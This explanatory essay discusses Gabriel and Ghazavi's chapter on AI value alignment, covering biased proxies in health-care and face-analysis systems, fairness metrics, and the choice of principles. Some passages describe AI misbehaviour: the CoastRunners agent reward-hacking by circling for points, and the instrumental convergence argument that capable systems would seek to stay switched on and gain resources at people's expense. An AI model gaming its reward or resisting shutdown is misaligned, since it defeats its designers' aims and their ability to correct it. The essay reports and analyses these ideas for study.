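# Gabriel and Ghazavi's "The Challenge of Value Alignment: from Fairer Algorithms to AI Safety"

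## Fairness research and safety research before 2021

*The Challenge of Value Alignment* is a chapter that Iason Gabriel, a political theorist at DeepMind, and Vafa Ghazavi wrote for the *Oxford Handbook of Digital Ethics* and posted online in January 2021. It is about value alignment, which means making artificial intelligence (AI) systems act according to human values and keeping them open to human control. Gabriel and Ghazavi connect research on biased algorithms with research on the safety of very capable AI, and argue that AI should follow principles that the many people it affects can endorse.

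Fairness researchers study bias, accountability and transparency in algorithms already in use. Safety researchers study how to keep AI systems, especially very capable ones, from pursuing unintended goals or causing large-scale harm. By 2020 each field had its own well-known cases, and understanding them requires some knowledge of machine learning.

### How a system gets its goal

A machine-learning model gets its behaviour from training, whereas older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. In supervised learning, developers give the model many past examples, each labelled with the answer the model should learn to predict, such as the diagnosis for a scan. Training adjusts the model until its predictions come close to the labels.

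In reinforcement learning, the model is an agent that acts in an environment, often a game or simulation, and receives a numerical reward. Gabriel and Ghazavi list four usual parts of such an agent. Its policy determines what it does in each situation, and the reward signal sets the goal it works towards. A value function predicts how much reward a situation will lead to in the long run, and a model of the environment predicts what will follow from an action. The agent tries different actions and revises its policy to earn more reward.

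Datasets rarely contain a direct measure of what designers care about, such as a patient's health or a well-driven race. Designers therefore have to choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises instead.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned that people who use a machine whose operation they cannot effectively interfere with must make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. One of his examples was a machine that plays war games. If its rules for victory differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win on points while sacrificing everything the country cares about, including the country's own survival.

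The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the problem its current name. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he wrote that value alignment fails when people, perhaps unintentionally, "imbue machines with objectives that are imperfectly aligned with our own". Russell's sentence covers only the choice of objective, but Gabriel and Ghazavi also use "value alignment" for the other danger Wiener warned about, that people could lose the power to step in.

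### Two studies of bias

American health systems run programmes for patients with complex needs, with dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to predict which patients will benefit most. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained the inputs, scores and training target of one widely used product, which outside researchers seldom get. They also had the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients whom it had scored at a large academic hospital. Patients who scored above the 97th percentile were automatically marked for the programme, and those above the 55th were referred to their doctors for consideration.

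Although the algorithm did not use race as an input, Black patients had to be sicker than White patients to get the same score. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, and White patients had 3.8.

The problem arose because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict each patient's medical costs as a proxy for medical need. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles that poorer patients face even with insurance, such as transport, work and child care, and to discrimination and mistrust between Black patients and the health system. An accurate forecast of cost therefore ranks a Black patient below an equally sick White one.

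Their test for bias was a form of calibration. Let R be the risk score and Y the outcome of interest. The score is unbiased in this sense if

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

which means that patients with the same score have the same outcome on average, whatever their race. With cost as Y, the equation roughly held: at the median score, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. With health as Y, it failed. An auditor who checked the algorithm only against its own target would have passed it.

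To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new predictors that differed only in their label and looked at who was in the highest-scoring 3%. Black patients made up 14.1% of that group when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The predictor trained on chronic conditions was better at identifying illness than the one trained on total cost, but somewhat worse at identifying high-cost patients. Its top group accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

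The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own records of 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. Black patients had a total of 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the difference by 84%, to 7,758.

Obermeyer and colleagues write that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This figure, the study's best known, comes from a simulation that replaces healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the Black and White patients at the margin are equally ill. None of the predictors they trained produced a share close to 46.5%.

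A badly chosen proxy does not explain every unfair system, though. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested commercial products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that label a face as male or female. Here the task was the same for every face, and the question was how well the products did it for different people. Existing test sets could not answer that, because lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. Buolamwini and Gebru built their own from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist supplied the definitive skin-type labels on a six-point scale, and the researchers split the scale in the middle into "lighter" and "darker". These were the error rates in spring 2017:

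| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

A buyer who saw only the first column would not have known what was in the second. Separate checks by sex and by skin type would not have been enough either, because Face++ did slightly better on darker men than on lighter men, and most of its errors were on darker women.

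The European portraits tended to be sharper, which might have explained the gap in error rates, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the pictures were of good and even quality and the members' skin types varied most. Error rates for darker women there ranged from 23.8% to 36.0%, while no other group's exceeded 5.7%. The study did not establish why the products failed. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or ways of presenting gender that were rare in the training data, but the companies' documentation did not describe that data.

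### The boat and the problem list

A famous case in safety research from the same years involves the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described it in 2016 on the blog of the AI company OpenAI. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train an agent to maximize its score, assuming that a high score meant a good race. As Gabriel and Ghazavi retell it, the agent drove in circles, hit obstacles, collected points, and got its high score without ever finishing. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward a system is trained on without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

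The boat and the health-care algorithm both did well on the measure their designers had chosen, but in each case that measure was a poor guide to what the designers wanted. The health-care algorithm, which predicted costs, accurately reproduced a pattern in American health spending, whereas the boat found a loophole by trial and error.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues set out a research programme on failures of this sort in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). Gabriel and Ghazavi discuss four problems from it, together with remedies that researchers had proposed by 2020:

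- **Reward hacking.** Designers can give the agent richer data, or have it pick at random among several very good outcomes so that it does not push one measure to the extreme. They can also build an agent that stays unsure what its true reward is, which gives it a reason to consult people.
- **Negative side effects.** An agent with the right goal may take the most efficient route to it and do damage on the way. One remedy compares the agent's effects with what would have happened otherwise and penalises disruption, above all changes that nobody can reverse.
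- **Unsafe exploration.** A learning agent has to try things, and some mistakes are too costly to make even once. Training in simulation helps, but the agent must still perform well outside it.
- **Costly evaluation.** Judging complex behaviour properly takes a lot of human time, so designers fall back on proxies. Someone who checks a cleaning robot's work only for visible dirt will not notice what it leaves under the furniture.

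The last item is the closest to Obermeyer's case, since there too the convenient measure stood in for one that was harder to get.

Other writers had the same concern about machines far more capable than any that then existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued for the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a machine with any level of intelligence could pursue any goal. If so, nobody should expect a more intelligent machine to have better values. David Hume had taken a similar view of human reason, while Derek Parfit and Peter Singer hoped that the capacity to reason might lead to moral insight. Bostrom and Russell both defended the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain means are useful to a capable system whatever its final goal, such as staying switched on, improving itself, and acquiring money and computing power. The system would pursue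 these means even at people's expense, so it could cause a catastrophe without any malice on its part or its makers'. Russell's remedy was again to make the machine uncertain about its objective, which would give it reason to defer to people and let them switch it off. Much of the criticism of Bostrom and Russell was that they were making predictions about systems nobody had built.

### Near-term and long-term

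Baum's (2018) *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* traces the split to the history of AI. Early researchers such as I. J. Good and Marvin Minsky expected machines to think at a human level before long. When this didn't happen, most of the field turned to narrow applications, and many came to see talk of general intelligence as a threat to their respectability. Then deep learning began to yield products such as medical diagnosis tools, while Bostrom's book and warnings from celebrities drew attention to long-term dangers.

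Some researchers sharply criticized concern about advanced AI. Kate Crawford, then a researcher at Microsoft, wrote in *The New York Times* in 2016 that this concern was "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and gave racism and sexism in algorithms as examples. The computer scientist Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

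Researchers focused on long-term risks also had an argument for dismissing work on present harms. If future lives count as much as present ones, and far more people may live in the future than are alive now, then even a small chance of a catastrophe that ends civilisation seems to outweigh almost any present harm. Baum finds it ironic that the principle of equality that leads people to oppose racial bias can also lead them to treat it as a low priority.

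"Near-term" and "long-term" became the usual names for the two sets of concerns, though hardly anyone defends them as accurate. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, point out that bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, and that "near-term" can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. "Long-term" makes those who adopt it sound farsighted, and it is probably wrong, because a failure to control AI could do serious harm within a decade. "Ethics" and "safety" are no better, because concern for future generations is an ethical position and biased policing software is a safety matter for the people it singles out.

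Between 2018 and 2020, three proposals tried to resolve the dispute or at least describe it better. Both factions, which Baum calls "presentists" and "futurists", include people who care what AI does to society and people who care mainly about the science. Baum proposed grouping the first kind together as "societalists" and the second as "intellectualists". Societalists could then work on professional norms, technical research and policy that served both time frames. Baum's example of such technical research was *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, because it described its problems in terms of near-term systems, Amodei thought they applied equally to later ones, and people from both factions praised it. Baum also expected norms to last, so researchers who now learn to care about the effects of present systems should still care when today's distant technology has become ordinary.

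Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, accepted the division between the two groups but argued that their concerns were connected. Decisions made now about research, policy and collaboration could strongly affect what happens later, so people with long-term worries have reason to follow present-day work. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also thought that researchers on present harms could use the long-term side's forecasting and contingency planning.

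Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, thought the distinction itself had too much prominence. In their reading it runs together four questions, each with a range of answers:

- how advanced the AI systems in question are (capabilities);
- how far into the future their effects reach (impacts);
- how well anyone understands the problem (certainty);
- how large the harm could be (extremity).

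Writers moved from one question to another without noticing. One guide to AI policy defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the technology is. The confusion also produced rebuttals that did not address the opposing argument. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's case had never depended on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the real disagreement was over how important and how tractable the problem was at that time.

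Separating capabilities from impacts also reveals neglected questions. For example, present-day algorithms may entrench inequality in ways that are hard to reverse. This is a long-term impact of near-term technology, so the usual labels don't clearly assign it to either fairness research or safety research.

Baum's proposal needs a coalition, which would still have to divide money and attention between present and future harms. Baum accepts disagreement over that division as normal ethical and political debate. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh ask each group to read the other's work, which doesn't require anyone to change sides. Prunkl and Whittlestone ask researchers to state which systems, effects and assumptions they have in mind. This makes it easier to see when a dispute is about whether living people have a stronger claim than future people, or about how fast AI will advance, though it won't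 settle either question. It was harder to say how deep the split ran, because measurements of it came only later. Baum relied on reading, observation and dealings with both factions, and Prunkl and Whittlestone relied on published definitions and arguments.

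## The argument of the 2021 chapter

Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which appeared three months before the chapter, divides value alignment into two questions. The technical question is how to make AI systems reliably do what they ought to do, and the normative question is which values they ought to have. The chapter concentrates on the normative question and connects it to older debates about technology. Gabriel and Ghazavi posted the chapter on 15 January 2021, and it became chapter 18 of the Oxford handbook, in the part on the ethical design of technology.

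Their argument has five steps:

1. No technology in large-scale use is neutral about values, because it makes some outcomes likelier than others. Designers therefore bear some responsibility for its effects.
2. AI raises this issue more sharply than simpler artefacts do. It has more "degrees of freedom", a phrase from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, so designers can build richer values into it, and people can judge it by its dispositions.
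3. Designers can write a moral theory into a system or have the system learn values from people's behaviour. Either way, somebody has to decide whose values count.
4. A system that follows its user's instructions, intentions or preferences can still do harm, because the user may be misinformed or want something unethical. Most safety research also assumes a single user, although AI affects many people.
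5. AI should therefore follow principles that the people it affects widely endorse, and societies should look for those principles through inclusive discussion. Gabriel and Ghazavi call this social value alignment.

### Low bridges and tomato harvesters

Gabriel and Ghazavi use the term "technology-value nexus" for the way technologies favour some outcomes over others. Their example is a set of Long Island bridges built under Robert Moses, who directed New York's park and road building from the 1920s. The political theorist Langdon Winner, in *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), wrote that Moses deliberately made about two hundred overpasses too low for twelve-foot buses. Poor and Black New Yorkers, who relied on buses, would have had trouble reaching Moses's park at Jones Beach.

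Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), Joerges traced it to two interviews, one with Moses's engineer Sidney Shapiro and one with a planner who had noticed the low bridges while driving and measured them. Joerges found no earlier source for the motive. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, higher bridges would have cost much more, and people without cars could reach Long Island by railway and ordinary roads. According to History News Network's *Fact Check*, the historian Kenneth Jackson also rejected the story because the landscape architect in charge of the bridges had given cost as the reason for their height.

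Campanella, a historian who had doubted the story, measured the bridges and concluded in *The True Measure of Robert Moses (and His Racist Bridges)* (2017) that Shapiro had been right. The average eastbound clearance on Moses's Southern State Parkway was 2.73 metres, against 3.08 and 3.13 metres on two other parkways of the period, according to the figures quoted in The Daily Parker's *The low-down on Robert Moses and the Southern State* (2017). A general ban on buses can't explain why Moses's bridges were lower than those on other parkways, but cost or taste might, so the evidence for the motive is still mainly what Shapiro told Caro.

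The chapter's claim does not depend on the bridges, because it is about what technologies do, whatever their designers intended. Winner gave better examples of such effects. Ordinary American buses, buildings and pavements kept many disabled people out of public life, mostly through neglect. The mechanical tomato harvester, developed at the University of California, saved five to seven dollars a ton, but each machine cost more than $50,000 and suited only large farms. Between the early 1960s and 1973, the number of tomato growers fell from about 4,000 to about 600. By the late 1970s mechanisation had eliminated an estimated 32,000 jobs, though nobody claimed that the inventors had wanted these results.

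Joerges (1999) raised a broader objection in *Scams Cannot be Busted*, a reply to critics. He doubted that Winner's claim held for "any technical artefact" and proposed to look for the power of things in the words of those who speak for them. A harvester does indeed do little by itself, and it drove out small growers in an economy where they could not afford one. This matters more for the designers' responsibility than for the claim about neutrality, since the people who set prices, rules and terms of use share that responsibility. For example, developers chose cost as the health-care algorithm's target, but hospitals chose to use its scores to steer patients towards extra care.

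### What AI adds

Unlike a low bridge, which does the same thing to every tall vehicle, a driverless car can respond differently to a child, a dog and a plastic bag, and its developers can change those responses. We can therefore judge the car by its dispositions, meaning how it would act in situations it has not yet met, much as we judge whether a driver is careful. This requires no view about whether the car has feelings or a mind.

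The extra freedom also makes AI harder to control, because a system with more possible actions has more ways to go wrong. Developers may not know what dispositions they have produced. For example, nobody designed the CoastRunners agent to drive in circles. Designers can still be responsible for the result, but their responsibility depends heavily on how well they test a system before releasing it.

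### Whose values a machine would learn

If designers write a moral theory into an AI system, they must first pick one, and people disagree about which is right. Learning from behaviour looks like a way round this. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a given reward r and searches for the best policy π:

π* = arg max E[r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + γ²r(s₂) + …],

where s₀, s₁ and so on are the situations that the agent passes through, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards. The system observes behaviour, assumes that it is close to optimal, and infers the reward that would explain it. The behaviour alone never settles the answer. A reward of zero everywhere makes all policies equally good, so it is consistent with anything anyone does, and researchers have to add assumptions to exclude it.

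Developers also have to decide whom the system should observe. Gabriel considers training it on the conduct of a moral expert, but someone would have to identify the expert. He also considers training it on the behaviour of many people, but someone would have to decide whether to include cruel people. Developers could also let many agents compete in a simulated society and keep the most moral ones, but they would need a standard for ranking the agents. In each case people may be mistaken, so a record of what they do or believe cannot establish what a machine ought to do.

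The chapter's main evidence on this point is *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), an online survey in the form of a game, which collected 39.61 million decisions from players in 233 countries and territories. In each scenario, a driverless car cannot avoid killing someone, and the player picks the preferable outcome. In one, the car's brakes have failed, and it will kill three elderly people crossing against the signal unless it swerves, which will kill its three passengers (a man, a woman and a boy). The scenarios vary in nine ways: whether the potential victims are humans or pets, passengers or pedestrians, many or few, male or female, young or old, fit or unfit, of high or low status, and crossing legally or not, and whether the car has to swerve to save them.

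Because several of these change at once, Awad and colleagues estimated the separate effect of each. For age it is

Pr(spared | young) − Pr(spared | old),

averaged over all the other features. The result was 0.49, which means that young characters were 49 percentage points likelier to survive. Players also strongly preferred saving humans over animals and more lives over fewer. They had weaker preferences for women, athletic people and people of high status. Among the 492,921 players who filled in a survey about themselves, differences in age, education, sex, income, politics and religion had little effect and reversed none of the preferences. Countries differed more, and fell into three broad clusters.

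Gabriel and Ghazavi consider the study inconclusive. It found some clear tendencies, but also cultural variation and some common preferences, such as the one for high-status people, that are hard to justify morally. They add that people in poorer countries gave more weight to high-status lives. This misreports the finding, which was about inequality within a country. *A Study on Driverless-Car Ethics Offers a Troubling Look Into Our Values* reports that players in countries with high economic inequality, such as Venezuela and Colombia, were more likely to spare an executive over a homeless person. The distinction between poverty and inequality matters because the United States is much richer than China but has a stronger preference for high status. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026) gives national scores for this preference, from 0 for the country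 where it is weakest to 1 for the country where it is strongest. Mexico scores 0.63, the United States 0.52, China 0.43 and Japan 0.37.

The game may have done much to produce this preference, because it gave players no way to treat people equally. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) put simplified versions of the dilemmas to people in the United States and Britain. When participants had to choose between men and women, 87.7% saved the women, but 97.9% of a different group chose equal treatment when they had that option. In another American sample, 84.7% wanted the car to ignore social status. These results weaken the chapter's example of a widely held but indefensible view. They also strengthen the argument that the example was meant to support, because whoever wrote the questions would decide whether a machine trained on the answers learned to favour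 executives.

*Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) describes a case in which researchers forgot this. Edmond Awad said the study was meant only to describe people's preferences, but researchers have since proposed using its data to automate decisions and to test whether an algorithm acts morally.

### From one user to many

Developers could set moral theory aside and have the system serve its user. Gabriel and Ghazavi examine several versions of this approach. A system that follows instructions literally will do what the user said even when the user meant something else, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold. A system that grasps what the user meant avoids this mistake, but will also help a user who means harm. A system that follows the user's preferences will act on any false beliefs behind them. For example, someone might buy a useless medicine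 because of a misleading advertisement, and a system that learned from the purchase would order more.

An AI system that follows the instructions of a well-informed and decent user can still affect people who gave it none. A navigation app that sends traffic past a school to save each driver five minutes may suit every driver, but the children and their parents had no say in this. Gabriel and Ghazavi therefore ask how to align AI with the different values that groups of people hold, especially when those groups are spread across the world.

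The previous steps show that someone has to choose the values and that no learning method can make the choice. They do not quite establish the case for social value alignment, because a company, a government or a panel of philosophers could do the choosing. The argument also needs the premise that nobody should impose values on people who reasonably reject them. Gabriel states this openly in the 2020 paper, where he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse on reflection. A reader who thinks that some moral theory is known to be true, and that fairness to people who reject it matters less, has no reason to accept the conclusion.

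The chapter's appeal to wide endorsement is also in tension with its treatment of the Moral Machine. If a common preference for saving high-status people doesn't justify programming cars to follow it, then popularity isn't enough to justify a principle. Gabriel and Ghazavi rely on inclusive discussion to distinguish endorsement from popularity, since people may give up a view when they have to defend it to those it would harm. Whether they do is an empirical question, and the answer depends partly on how the discussion works.

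### How far the two fields share a problem

Gabriel and Ghazavi claim "important continuities" between fairness research and safety research, but they overlook the closest one. They list the health-care algorithm among systems that performed poorly for some groups, but it predicted costs about equally well for Black and White patients. Its developers caused the problem by choosing to predict costs, much as the developers of the CoastRunners agent did by choosing to reward points. This is the nearest case to reward hacking in the fairness literature, although the algorithm only made predictions and did not search for ways to exploit its objective.

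The facial-analysis products belong on the chapter's list. They had a clear target but missed it far more often for darker-skinned women, and a better proxy would not obviously have fixed that. Like the health-care algorithm, they looked good overall but served some people much worse than others. The boat race does not have this problem, because everyone involved wanted the boat to finish. So the fields have at least two problems in common, bad proxies and neglect of some of the people affected, and only the health-care case is an example of both.

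The philosopher Travis LaCroix makes a stronger claim. LaCroix's textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem* (2025) treats bias as a case of misalignment, and LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, developed the theory for a leading fairness conference. It borrows from the economics of delegation, in which a "principal", such as a client, gives a task to an "agent", such as a lawyer. With AI, a person delegates a task to a system, and misalignment can arise in three ways:

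- **Objectives.** The system optimises a proxy that does not capture what the principal wants.
- **Information.** The principal cannot see or check what the system is doing.
- **Principals.** Several people have a stake in the system and want different things, so it may serve some at the expense of others.

Fixing one of these problems does not fix the others, and they can make each other worse. In LaCroix's example of predictive policing, arrest records are a biased proxy for crime, and the communities that the software singles out have the least access to ways of correcting it. LaCroix therefore sees alignment mainly as a matter of governance, and the useful question as whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and what is given up to achieve this.

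Nyrup (2026), reviewing Travis LaCroix's textbook *Artificial Intelligence and the Value Alignment Problem*, fully accepts its account of objectives because it replaces vague talk of values with a definite class of problems that covers both present and future systems. Nyrup is less convinced by the other two categories. A lawyer usually knows more than the client about the lawyer's work, whereas an AI system may have no usable information about itself. Nyrup also finds the third category too broad when it includes everyone AI harms. If a child dies in a mine that supplies minerals for microchips, part of the injustice is that she had no place in the delegation at all. Nyrup suggests keeping "value alignment problem" for bad objectives and treating it as one part of a larger class of problems with delegated tasks.

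On Nyrup's narrower definition, the health-care algorithm is clearly an alignment failure. The facial-analysis errors are one only if unrepresentative data counts as a proxy for the people whose faces the product will classify. This distinction fits the evidence better than a single label for every harm. It is also compatible with the chapter, where Gabriel and Ghazavi claim that the fields are connected but not that they share a common cause.

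The chapter does not cite the earlier papers by Baum, by Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, and by Prunkl and Whittlestone that tried to bring the two sides together. Those papers were largely about how researchers should cooperate and describe their disagreements. Gabriel and Ghazavi add the question of whose values AI should follow, which both sides have to answer, but they do not say how to divide money and attention between present and future harms.

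### Whether the choice of values can wait

A safety researcher might accept all this and still think it premature, because developers can't use an agreement on the right principles until they can reliably instil a goal of any kind in a system. Everyone agreed on what the CoastRunners agent was supposed to do, for example, but it did something else.

Gabriel had discussed a related view in 2020, which he called the "simple thesis". The view is that developers can solve the technical problem in a way that lets them load any values they like afterwards. Some who hold it infer that the philosophy can be postponed. Gabriel replied that the training method may limit which values developers can load. For example, act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the greatest total happiness, has the same maximising structure as reinforcement learning, so it may be comparatively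 easy to instil.

Rights work differently. If people have a right not to be killed for their organs, it does not lapse when enough patients need transplants. An agent that simply adds up rewards will accept a violation whenever the gain is large enough. Designers can instead have it maximise reward subject to a limit,

maximise E[Σ r] subject to E[Σ c] ≤ d,

where c measures violations and d is the most that the designers will allow. But Gabriel points out that such methods require designers to specify the constraints completely in advance, and tend to respect them only approximately.

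Gabriel also thought Kantian and contractualist theories would be hard to instil because they require an agent to understand reasons, which most systems in 2020 could not do. Language models can now discuss moral reasons at length, so this part of the reply is dated. The point about maximising holds up better because developers still use reinforcement learning, often with a reward based on people's ratings of a model's answers.

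Gabriel says that training methods may favour some values, but does not show that any method rules one out. The possibility is still a reason not to leave the philosophy until last, because developers who settle on a method first could discover too late that it handles rights badly. Gabriel recommends making compatibility with many moral views an aim of the technical work, but in 2020 nobody knew how to do this work for very capable systems.

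## The search for principles a divided public can accept, 2020 to 2026

The American political philosopher John Rawls held that reasonable people will go on disagreeing about morality even after free discussion, a premise known as reasonable pluralism. If he was right, someone who discovered the true moral theory still could not expect to convince everyone else of it. In the 2020 paper, Gabriel therefore asked how people who disagree about morality could choose principles fairly, rather than which moral theory is true. He took three possible answers from political theory.

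### Rights, the veil and the vote

One answer is to look for an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different moral or religious reasons. Gabriel suggests human rights as a candidate. Some people support them because they hold human life sacred, others because they see a contract between citizen and state, and others because rights tend to make people better off.

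The most widely accepted human rights give designers the least guidance. Nearly everyone endorses a right not to suffer violence, but it only rules actions out and helps little in deciding what a system should aim for. Rights to food or health care would help more, but they have much less support worldwide. Human rights also mainly concern what states owe to individuals, so someone has to work out what they require of a machine.

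Gabriel also considered the codes of AI ethics that companies, governments and others had published. Anna Jobin and colleagues had compared 84 of them in 2019 and found that they converged on transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy, but differed on what these principles meant and how to apply them. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia were underrepresented. Gabriel concluded that talk of a consensus on AI might be premature.

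Another answer is Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose principles without knowing their own position or beliefs. Gabriel expected them to want AI that is safe and open to human control. They might also insist that it benefit the worst-off, and in a strong version of this requirement, AI would not count as aligned until it had helped the poorest people in the world. However, they would need to know what kind of AI the principles were for. A personal assistant, a company's product and a system that runs a welfare office might each need different principles, and in 2020 nobody knew which forms advanced AI would take.

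People could also combine their existing views, which is the subject of social choice theory. The trouble here goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in the eighteenth century. Suppose three voters rank three aims for an AI system:

- Voter 1: safety, privacy, openness
- Voter 2: privacy, openness, safety
- Voter 3: openness, safety, privacy

Two of the three prefer safety to privacy, two prefer privacy to openness, and two prefer openness to safety, so the majority has no consistent ranking. Kenneth Arrow later proved that, with three or more options, every rule for turning individual rankings into a collective one violates at least one of a few mild conditions.

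Gabriel was more hopeful about a democratic version, in which people discuss and vote on general principles without trying to add up all their preferences. Principles chosen this way would have legitimacy because people would have endorsed them. But someone must first decide who votes and by what rule, and a vote on that raises the same questions again.

Gabriel and Ghazavi adopt the first answer in their 2021 chapter, hoping that the inclusive discussion they call for will produce a global overlapping consensus. They argue that people have a right to influence technologies that profoundly affect them and, following John Stuart Mill, that each person has only part of the truth. Their position also includes much of the democratic answer, since the consensus gets its authority from the discussion.

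### What agreement on "fairness" leaves open

Fairness is on almost every list of AI principles. Suppose a court wants a fair tool for predicting which defendants will reoffend, and tries one on two groups of 1,000 people each. In the first group 500 will reoffend, and in the second 200 will. In each group, the tool flags 80% of the reoffenders, and 80% of the people it flags do reoffend.

| | First group | Second group |
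|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-reoffenders flagged | 20% | 5% |

The tool's maker can call it fair because flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups. But a defendant who would not have reoffended can object that non-reoffenders in the first group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the second. The court could require the tool to wrongly flag 20% of non-reoffenders in the second group too. But if the tool still caught 80% of reoffenders there, it would flag 160 people rightly and 160 wrongly, so only half of the people it flagged in that group would reoffend.

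Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved the general result. Let p be the share of a group that reoffends, PPV the share of flagged people who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it wrongly flags. Then

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If a tool's flags are correct equally often in two groups, but the outcome it predicts is more common in one group than the other, its false positive and false negative rates cannot both be the same across the groups, unless the tool never flags anyone wrongly.

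This explained a dispute over COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS was nearly twice as likely to rate Black defendants as high-risk as White ones. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally accurate for both groups. Both were right, because recorded reoffending rates in the Florida data differed, at 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White ones. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". People who agree that AI should be fair still have to decide which mistakes matter most and who should bear them.

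### Choosing behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, including Gabriel, tested the veil on real people in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023). They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for a cash bonus, from fields that ranged from rich to very poor. The other three members were really bots. The participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow when helping the group. It could collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with rich fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, while others, behind the veil, learned this only afterwards.

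The veil made people more likely to favour the worst-off. The odds of that choice (the number who made it divided by the number who did not) were 9.3 times as high behind the veil in the first study and 2.6 times as high in the second, which had 890 participants. They were 2.2 times as high when people played a real-time game, and 4.5 times as high when they knew the others were bots. In the fifth study, the researchers showed 235 people charts labelled only "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no significant effect. The words "most disadvantaged" may therefore have caused part of the earlier effect, although a study of this size could also have missed a modest effect.

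After the harvest, the researchers gave each participant a new field and asked which principle they would now choose. In the second study, among participants who had first chosen to help the worst-off, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept to that principle when it no longer suited them, compared with 30% of those who had known their field. There was no such effect among participants who had chosen the largest harvest, where the figures were 29% and 33%. The veil seems to have strengthened commitment to helping the worst-off, not to principles in general. The new round was hypothetical, so nobody lost money by keeping to their choice.

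Weidinger and colleagues examined whether people behind the veil of ignorance were choosing only to protect themselves in case they got a poor field. In the first study, mentions of fairness explained 51.2% of the variation in their choices, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and 2.5% for liberal or conservative views. But participants gave their reasons after choosing, so some may have been justifying a choice they had made on other grounds.

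The results support the veil as a way of getting people to think past their own interests. They are weaker evidence about agreement between people with conflicting moral beliefs, because this veil hid only the participant's field. Rawls's version also hides religion and moral outlook, which no experiment can make people forget. Participants chose between only two principles, both written by the researchers, and the first three studies recruited only people living in the United Kingdom.

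Even a perfect experiment would not answer Ronald Dworkin's objection to Rawls from the 1970s, that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement and cannot bind anyone. If most people would choose a principle behind the veil of ignorance, that is a reason to think it fair, but it does not give a company the public's permission to use it.

### Principles from the public

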